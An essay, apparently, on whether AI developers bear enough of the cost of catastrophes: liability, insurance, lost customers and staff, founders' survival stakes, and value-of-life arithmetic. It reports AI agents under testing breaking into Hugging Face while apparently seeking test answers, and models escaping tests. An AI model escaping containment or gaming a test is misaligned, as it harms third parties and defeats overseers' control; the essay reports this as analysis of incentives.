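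The main objection is that there may be too few near misses. Suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion for any one incident. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can in theory charge developers for a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If there are only ten, they can charge for one costing $1 trillion. Weil accepts this limit, and also that courts would have to estimate how bad each near miss could have been, which nobody yet knows how to do well. If the jury in the drug trial had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the extra damages would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million.

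Friedman would make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, measured by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. If five developers worth $1 trillion each shared liability for a $16 trillion harm, the most developers could lose in total would rise from $1 trillion to $5 trillion. Victims would still bear more than two thirds of the harm, but every developer would have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them.

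Making rivals share the bill could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. That company would then have as much to lose as it does now, but no more, so any extra caution would have to come from pressure by its rivals. He also worries that bankrupting a developer could backfire, for example if it was close to a safety breakthrough. Asking rivals to pay earlier would avoid this but bring back some of the moral hazard.

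A third option is to make developers buy insurance. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, suggests requiring coverage only for catastrophes. One specialized insurer would cover the few leading developers, which would ideally own it together. No developer could meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

Insurance is attractive because the insurer charges for the risk before anything goes wrong. If a policy covered $100 billion and the yearly chance of a full claim was one in 1,000, the insurer would need to charge at least $100 million a year. A developer that halved the chance could save $50 million a year, as long as the insurer could tell.

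Insurers may struggle to price the risk of an AI catastrophe, because they usually base prices on past claims and there have been no AI catastrophes. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the market for insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built the means to check their clients' security, which they needed to control the risk. If insurers can't check what developers do either, compulsory insurance could even make developers less careful, because somebody else would pay for their mistakes.

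### Lost customers, lost staff and new rules

A catastrophe can hurt a developer even if it never loses in court. Anthropic's prospectus lists damage to customers' trust alongside liability and regulatory costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A company can lose sales within days, possibly years before a lawsuit ends.

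Customers may leave a developer that has harmed only strangers because they care about the victims, fear being harmed next, or don't want to be associated with the developer. Customers with none of these reasons will keep buying. The threat of losing customers therefore deters a developer only to the extent that its customers care about such harm.

A subscriber who wouldn't pay $24 a year for a safety program might still be angry enough after a catastrophe to switch to a rival, especially if switching was free. A developer that expected this would have a reason to be careful even though nobody had paid it to be. But customers can also react badly to caution. Anthropic warned that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could hurt its relationships with customers.

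Employees may be harder to ignore than customers, because a leading AI researcher is much harder to replace than a subscriber. Several researchers who leave together can do lasting damage. Seven people quit OpenAI to found Anthropic in January 2021, reportedly in part because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Less than six years later, Anthropic was worth over $1 trillion and was one of OpenAI's main competitors.

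Money can make employees more or less willing to resign on principle. Anthropic's listing made thousands of them very rich. An employee who has just sold millions of dollars in shares can afford to resign, but one who will receive most of their shares over the next three years would give up a lot of money by leaving. In either case, employees can react only to dangers they know about, and a company can keep some of its work secret from most of its staff.

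Governments can act on behalf of people who aren't customers or employees, so new rules are perhaps the best substitute for customer demand. But new rules usually apply to the whole industry. If they cost four equally large developers $40 billion in total, the developer whose accident prompted them would pay only $10 billion. Trout expects an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 to damage the whole industry's reputation too. That accident made the public warier of every reactor, including those with good safety records.

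A government might also rescue a developer it considered too important to lose. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that hope of a rescue can encourage.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged responsibility and that the agents ran on two of its models, one unreleased. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

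The harm was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but it fell on a third party. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its products or its customers' data, so its customers were in much the same position as a pizza parlor's customers after one of the parlor's delivery vans hits a pedestrian.

Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when the incident happened and was in the news. He attributes this mainly to the quality of the models, since people disliked several versions of Claude and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

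OpenAI did worse later. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly results were almost 20% below its own projections. However, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) had reported revenue of nearly $70 billion at the start of October. If growth did stop, it stopped more than two months after the break-in became public, so the break-in is unlikely to be the main reason.

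Investors remained willing to fund OpenAI. In early November, it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Disappointing revenue is a simpler explanation for the $150 billion difference than worries about safety or lawsuits, though those worries could account for some of it.

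Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. He asked it for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (TechSpot, 2026). OpenAI hadn't agreed to either request by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, so $100 million is less than a day's revenue.

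Delangue's decision also shows a gap in Weil's proposal. The break-in looks like the sort of near miss for which Weil would have courts award punitive damages, but they can't do so unless the victim sues. A company that works with AI developers every day may well prefer a friendly settlement.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public and calling the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

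The penalties could be trivial for OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI and its foundation. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes. The court would have to find five million violations for the penalties to reach 1% of OpenAI's valuation. It might find that many if it counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

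Besides fines, California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants the court to order changes in how the company works. These demands could matter more than the fines, and an order that slowed testing could cost OpenAI far more. The suit has only just begun, so the final cost may still be large, but over the first four months the incident appears to have cost the company's owners very little.

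### DuPont and the delayed bill

The chemical company DuPont has a much longer record, which Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales studied in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017). For decades, DuPont used the chemical C8 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 the company knew that C8 had reached local drinking water, and executives met to discuss whether to reduce emissions, but DuPont kept releasing it. Scientists later linked C8 to several diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

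The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion. In 2017, it and Chemours, a company it had created from its Teflon business and other operations, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales examined internal documents that had come out in the trials and concluded that polluting had been a rational choice for the company, not the result of ignorance, bad luck or poor oversight. Even with a realistic chance of getting caught, DuPont could expect to make more money by polluting, although preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

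Delay helps explain why a $1 billion bill can fail to deter a company. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year values $1 billion due in 30 years at $57 million today. If it also sees only a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the expected cost falls to $14 million, so it would refuse to spend $20 million on cleaner equipment to avoid the bill.

DuPont could afford to pay damages, but the threat of liability still didn't deter it from polluting because those damages were uncertain and far off. Reputation didn't deter it much either, since most people who bought Teflon pans lived far from the plant and had never heard of C8. Shapira and Zingales argue that courts, regulators and customers all failed to stop the pollution because DuPont controlled most of the information about what it was doing.

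An AI catastrophe would probably be harder to hide than a chemical in the water, and the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in within the month. Smaller warning signs are easier to hide. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. If the complaint is right about the disclosures, customers and investors didn't know about most of these incidents and so couldn't have reacted to them.

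## What developers lose in a catastrophe that kills everyone

Lawsuits and lost sales can't deter a developer from causing an extinction, but the developers would die too, and many people find that reassuring. Nobody wants to build the thing that kills them, so surely founders will be careful. This argument relies on four premises:

1. Founders value their own lives.
2. They believe AI could kill everyone.
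3. Their decisions affect whether it does.
4. They have less to gain by going ahead than they risk losing.

Defenders of the argument rightly point out that extinction differs from an ordinary externality because it would kill AI executives too. DuPont's executives, by contrast, didn't have to drink the water near their plant. It isn't obvious why founders who knew all the facts would race towards their own deaths. On this view, the main danger is that a developer may release a lethal system because nobody can predict what it will do, and a tax on AI wouldn't help anyone predict it.

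However, founders partly choose how much they know about a model's dangers. A founder who is unsure how dangerous a model is can delay its release for a year to test it, and how long she is willing to wait depends on how much of the possible loss she takes into account when deciding.

### One life each

A founder has only one life to lose, just like a customer, so she bears no larger a share of the harm, but she has more influence over the risk.

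Suppose another year of safety work would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. A selfish founder would value that year as much as avoiding a 1% chance of her own death, so she would probably give up a lot for it. A subscriber who changes the probability by one in ten billion has 100 million times less reason to act. But the same year of work would save 80 million lives on average, and the founder counts only the benefit to herself, which is a hundredth of a life.

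Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you and two relatives in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, even though the driver would also be risking his own life. As one of four people in the car, he would bear a quarter of the loss, a far larger share than any AI founder would bear in human extinction.

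Founders bear a small share of the loss but would get a much larger share of the gain. Each Anthropic founder owns stock worth roughly $20 billion, and success would also bring fame and power that most people won't get. If their share of the gain were as small as their share of the loss, they would weigh the two much as anyone else would, and the small share of the loss wouldn't matter.

A founder's shares give her little extra reason to fear extinction, because she would not be alive to experience the financial loss. The shares pay off only if she survives, so giving her more of them increases her reward for going ahead with development without adding much to what she would lose if everyone died. A billionaire's life may be more enjoyable than a subscriber's, but surely not thousands of times more, so the billionaire would not have thousands of times more to lose.

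Outside investors also have little financial reason to account for the risk of extinction. An investor who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone might pay almost as much for the shares as one who sees no chance, since neither could use the money if everyone died. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still valued the company at over $1 trillion.

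### What founders and staff have said

Many of the people building AI say they believe the danger is real. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

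Some have given numbers. Häggström traces Amodei's best-known estimate to a 2023 interview, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several others.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization |
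| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Reported in September 2026 | Up to 20% | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |

People often fail to distinguish a catastrophe that kills everyone from one that many people survive. Nolan describes Amodei's 10–25% estimate as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's own words would also cover a catastrophe with many survivors.

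The numbers are also guesses. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that they sound scientific but have no data behind them, and she's right about the data. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they point out that a guess can be too low as easily as too high.

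The accuracy of the estimates hardly matters to the survival argument, though, as long as developers believe them enough to act on them. A founder who wrongly believes she has a 10% chance of dying has as much reason to be careful as one who is right.

Amodei has estimated a 10–25% chance that AI goes wrong, and he presented the other side of that estimate, a 75–90% chance that everything goes fine, as good news. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of a serious structural failure over 50 years is below 1 in 100,000. Even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers have become used to such numbers, and that some accept the arguments for extinction without imagining their own friends and children dead.

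That would explain how someone can sincerely report a 10% risk and still go to work, but it's a guess about what other people think. A calm tone is weak evidence of disbelief, since surgeons and soldiers also learn to talk calmly about death.

### Why people take risks with their own lives

Even someone who fully believes in a danger may not avoid it. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, built a rocket car and a rocket plane in the 1920s. In 1930 one of his experimental engines exploded and killed him, and his apprentice then developed better precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares list several such inventors. These cases show that having your own life at stake doesn't guarantee caution, though we can't tell from them how many other inventors were careful because they wanted to live.

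The first nuclear test is a closer parallel. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, so three of them studied the risk. They judged ignition very unlikely, although they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in July 1945. Fear for their own lives may have helped persuade the physicists to check, but it didn't make them wait until they were certain.

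Founders may also doubt that their choices matter. Musk, who had warned for years that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had stopped holding back because "it's happening whether I do it or not". He added that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it. If a founder thinks the chance of extinction is 20% with her company and 19.9% without it, she would expect quitting to lower her own chance of dying by only 0.1 percentage points.

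This excuse is more convincing from an engineer than from a chief executive, whose decisions may lead rivals to speed up or slow down. A chief executive also has a strong motive to underestimate that influence.

Katja Grace makes a related argument in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). She imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or call off the project. He believes that models above some size will be an existential threat, but sees only a 1% chance that this one is big enough. Calling off the project would badly damage his career. If it would end his career entirely, he would have to value humanity's future more than 100 times as much as his career to think stopping worthwhile.

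He might face the same choice again with the next model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction for the benefits of continuing to develop AI. Häggström warns against applying a limit like that to each release separately. At 2% per release, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases, even though each release seemed acceptable to whoever approved it.

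### When a longer life is worth the risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped draw attention to extinction risk, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that selfish people have a reason to accept a lot of it. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation. A patient who refuses surgery is unlikely to die today but will probably die of the disease before long. Similarly, everyone alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring about that improvement.

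He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

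The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom acknowledges that most people probably don't, and that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he discounts future years by 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44% in his simple choice between launching now and never launching. That is still far above any estimate Amodei has given, so a founder who feared AI and wanted to live could still choose to build it if they thought these were the only two options.

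But a developer can also wait, and Bostrom's more detailed models include that option. The best delay in these models is usually less than ten years. In many of them, the best plan is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

The selfish cost of waiting is the chance of dying in the meantime. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. The chance of living through the launch would then be:

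| | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy founder with a 0.2% chance of dying this year | 90% | 90.8% |
| Seriously ill person with a 20% chance of dying this year | 90% | 72.8% |

The founder should wait, but the ill person shouldn't. Bostrom argues more generally that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people whose lives are comfortable and secure. A healthy billionaire therefore has less reason to hurry than most people. If founders hurry anyway, living longer probably isn't their main motive. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as other possible motives for hurrying, but doesn't include them in his calculations.

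His models also overstate the harm from a short delay. They normally set everyone's chance of dying at 2.5% a year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it fits Bostrom's own remark about the coin toss. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. A patient chooses the risk of heart surgery for himself, but a founder who launches superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of them to agree first.

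Bostrom restricts the paper to the interests of people alive today and says that it doesn't imply particular policies by itself. That restriction makes the paper less useful as a guide for governments but a good description of how a selfish founder might reason. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, because they have no reason to count future generations who would never be born.

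### Have founders and staff acted on their fears?

Anyone can say they fear a catastrophe, so it helps to look at what people have given up. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had previously worked, but his accusation was unlikely to raise their value.

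Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the safety work inadequate to that pressure rather than fake.

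Other people had quit over safety before Coxon. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023; Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024; and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post reached far more people, with over 100 million views, but Lichtenberg rightly warns that popularity doesn't make a claim more credible.

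Hubinger kept his job after publicly agreeing with Coxon and adding that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Someone who fears extinction may leave to avoid contributing to it, or join in the hope of preventing it, so we can't measure fear by counting resignations.

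Founders have mostly asked for everyone to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, Amodei said the industry needed to slow down, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

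Six weeks later, Anthropic published its prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it must achieve this or lose to its rivals.

A founder who sincerely fears a catastrophe might call for a joint slowdown without slowing down alone, even though this looks hypocritical. If she thinks rivals would overtake her, she would expect to lose a lot by slowing down alone while barely reducing her chance of dying. But a founder who didn't believe in the danger could also call for a joint slowdown, because she would lose little unless everyone agreed. We can therefore infer little about a founder's beliefs from such a call.

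*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that after AI models escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, each company independently paused some evaluations while it added monitoring and safeguards. These pauses suggest that developers will accept short delays after a scare, but we can't infer from them whether founders would give up their lead, a sacrifice that a 10% chance of dying might seem to justify.

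### Marketing and motivated reasoning

Skeptics explain the warnings more simply as marketing, because a product that could end the world sounds very powerful. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and some readers took it for advertising.

The prospectus is evidence against this theory. If fear helped sell shares, the prospectus was the obvious place to use it, but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Coxon also wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that executives tone down their fears when they talk to the press. Marketing may have mattered more earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015, talking about the end of the world could help an executive raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders.

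Motivated reasoning is a bigger problem for the survival argument, because it can affect completely sincere people. A founder's billions of dollars and life's ambition depend on the belief that the risk is manageable. Nobody can measure the risk, so she can settle on a convenient figure without contradicting any data. If the true risk is 30% and she convinces herself it is 3%, she will be only a tenth as careful as a selfish person with an accurate estimate.

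Developers may be driven more by glory and ambition than by profit, as Häggström guesses Amodei is. He also describes a "we can handle it" culture at AI companies, in which people assume they'll solve the safety problems in time. A founder who believes that may conclude that she's safest if her own company develops powerful AI first, which would make her wish to stay alive a reason to hurry.

### Caring about everyone else

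A founder might also be careful because she cares about other people, which is probably a better reason than self-interest. Suppose she cares about each stranger one-millionth as much as she cares about herself. The deaths of eight billion strangers would then matter to her 8,000 times as much as her own death.

Few people add up lives this way. Grace notes that people rarely give large amounts of money to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006, in a passage he and Soares quote, that people who would never hurt a child can discuss the end of humanity calmly. So a founder may care much more about others than about her selfish stake, but still much less than the arithmetic suggests.

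An altruist might also want to go faster. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay means about 62 million people die before superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, the delay would be worth it for people alive today only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth, and by that count a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk would be worth 10 billion lives.

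Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that different kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win, and called him a "specieist" for favoring humans. A founder with that view might not regard human extinction as a loss in the way his customers would.

Most founders seem to want humanity to survive, but that hasn't kept them out of the business. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Worry about who would build it then helped create three more companies that are trying to do so. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but didn't trust DeepMind to achieve it, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn didn't trust OpenAI.

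## Customer, founder and company compared in numbers

A founder could lose a fortune as well as their life. To illustrate how much difference the fortune makes, this section assumes a developer worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its listing, and a founder who owns 1.8% of it, or about $20 billion. It also assumes that the customer is one of 8.3 billion people who share the harm from any disaster equally. Real disasters never hit everyone equally, and the harms below are round numbers, so the results are not a forecast.

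### Losses in three disasters

Suppose first that courts always make the company pay, up to everything it is worth. The losses, with each one's share of the total harm in brackets, would be:

| | $50 billion harm | $5 trillion harm | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $50 billion (100%) | $1.1 trillion (22%) | No damages to pay |
| Founder | $0.9 billion (1.8%) | $20 billion (0.4%) | One life (1 in 8.3 billion) |
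| Customer | $6 (1 in 8.3 billion) | $600 (1 in 8.3 billion) | One life (1 in 8.3 billion) |

The founder's loss is part of the company's, since she bears 1.8% of whatever it pays. The customer's losses are shown before any compensation. If the company paid its victims the full $50 billion, the customer would get her $6 back. After the $5 trillion disaster, she would recover at most about $130 of her $600.

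The founder's loss relative to the customer's shrinks as the disaster gets worse. In the smallest disaster, the founder loses 150 million times as much as the customer. In the $5 trillion disaster, the customer's loss is 100 times larger, but the founder's is only 22 times larger because limited liability caps it, so she loses 33 million times as much as the customer. In an extinction, they lose the same.

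Now suppose the company has only a 10% chance of having to pay, perhaps because victims can't prove negligence. The expected losses become:

| | $50 billion harm | $5 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Company | $5 billion (10%) | $110 billion (2.2%) |
| Founder | $90 million (0.18%) | $2 billion (0.04%) |
| Customer | $6 | $600 |

The founder now expects to bear about $1 of every $2,500 of harm in the larger disaster. That estimate is probably too low, since the company could lose customers and investors without losing in court. Her true share likely falls between the figures in the two tables.

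To decide whether to release a model, the founder would compare her gain with her loss in a disaster multiplied by the probability the release adds. Suppose the release would raise the company's value by 1%, which is worth $200 million to her, and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the $5 trillion disaster. Even if the company were certain to pay, her expected loss would be $20 million, so she would go ahead. She would stop only if the release added more than one percentage point of risk, or ten points if the company had a 10% chance of paying. If the owners had to bear all of the harm, they would stop at about 0.2 points, where expected harm equals the company's $11 billion gain.

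### Putting a price on a small risk of death

The same calculation for extinction requires a price on the founder's life. Economists normally use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose a hazard gives each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, so it kills one of them on average. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the total the group would pay to save one life.

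Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from behavior, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies use the results to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Ten million dollars is a common round figure, though the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year.

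Suppose the release adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If the founder's life is worth $10 million, the added risk costs her $10,000. If it is worth $1 billion, the added risk costs her $1 million, but her shares would still gain $200 million, 200 times as much. If ten million subscribers were equally responsible for the release, each would have added one in ten billion to the risk. If a subscriber's life is worth $10 million, her contribution costs her a tenth of a cent.

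On these figures, a selfish founder would give the risk of extinction almost no weight. But by the same arithmetic, she would accept certain death for a 1% rise in her shares, because the $200 million gain is more than the $10 million assigned to her life. Nobody would take that deal, so the method must be wrong for at least some cases.

### Why the method fails for large risks

Multiplying a risk by $10 million assumes that a 1 in 100 chance of death is 100 times as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance. That can't be right for what people would pay to avoid a risk, because they run out of money, or for what they would accept as compensation for taking one, because money is little use to somebody who is probably going to die.

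Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, derives a formula that allows for both. In its simplest version, a change *δ* in someone's chance of surviving the year leaves them no better or worse off if their wealth becomes:

**New wealth = w / (1 + δ/s)^(sV/w)**

Here *w* is their current wealth, *s* is their current chance of surviving the year and *V* is the value of a statistical life. This version assumes that money has no value to them after death and that *V* rises in proportion to wealth. For someone with $60,000, a 99% chance of surviving and a *V* of $10 million, it gives:

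| Size of the risk | Risk × $10 million | Would pay to remove it | Would demand to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $1,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $10,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $260,000 |

The same person would demand $2.6 trillion to accept a 1 in 10 chance of dying, so no realistic payment would be enough. Simple multiplication gives only $1 million. Hammitt also doubts the $48,600 figure, because households with that sort of income spend about $54,000 a year on everything, including housing and food.

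The founder's $10,000 looks so low because the $10 million figure is for an average American, and she has $20 billion. The size of the risk doesn't explain it, since simple multiplication is only about 10% off for a risk of 1 in 1,000.

### How much a billionaire's life is worth to her

Someone with $60,000 would refuse a 1% increase in wealth, or $600, in exchange for a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, because they would want more than $10,000 to take that risk. If the founder weighs money against her life in the same proportions, she would want more than $3 billion, so she should refuse her 1% increase too.

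Whether she does depends on how quickly the value of a life rises with wealth, which economists express as an elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, doubling somebody's wealth doubles the amount. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds about 41%. Starting from $10 million for a person with $60,000, the founder's figures would be:

| Elasticity | Value of the founder's life to her | Cost to her of a 0.1-point risk |
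|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | $5.8 billion | $5.8 million |
| 0.9 | $930 billion | $930 million |
| 1 | $3.3 trillion | $3.3 billion |

The cost equals her $200 million gain at an elasticity of about 0.8, and published estimates fall on both sides of that. Hammitt reports that surveys usually give an elasticity below 1, and often below 0.5. But most studies measure income, and one that estimated the wealth of Swiss respondents found 0.90 to 0.96. He also cites a few estimates well above 1. All these estimates come from people of ordinary wealth, and applying them to someone with 333,000 times as much money is close to guesswork.

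So the case for ignoring a founder's own risk of death is much weaker than the $10,000 figure suggests. A selfish founder who already has everything money can buy might well turn down $200 million to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

The founder would still ignore nearly all of the harm. A 0.1-percentage-point increase in extinction risk kills 8.3 million people on average, a loss of $83 trillion at $10 million per life. Even the largest cost in the table, $3.3 billion, is only about 1/25,000 of that. The $83 trillion is a high estimate, because most of the research on the value of reducing fatal risks covers rich countries, according to *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, and people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk. But even at $1 million per life, the founder would count only about 1/2,500 of the loss.

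### What people should pay if they acted together

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much the United States should spend if it counted the whole risk to its people. He starts with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending removed the whole risk.

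It probably wouldn't, so Jones builds a model in which safety spending *x* reduces the risk of extinction with diminishing returns:

**Remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

*δ₀* is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the largest fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and *α* measures how effective the spending is. People choose *x* by weighing consumption now against their chance of living to enjoy the future.

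In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones discounts the future by about 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations.

Those assumptions look rather pessimistic about safety research, but the model still recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

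| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
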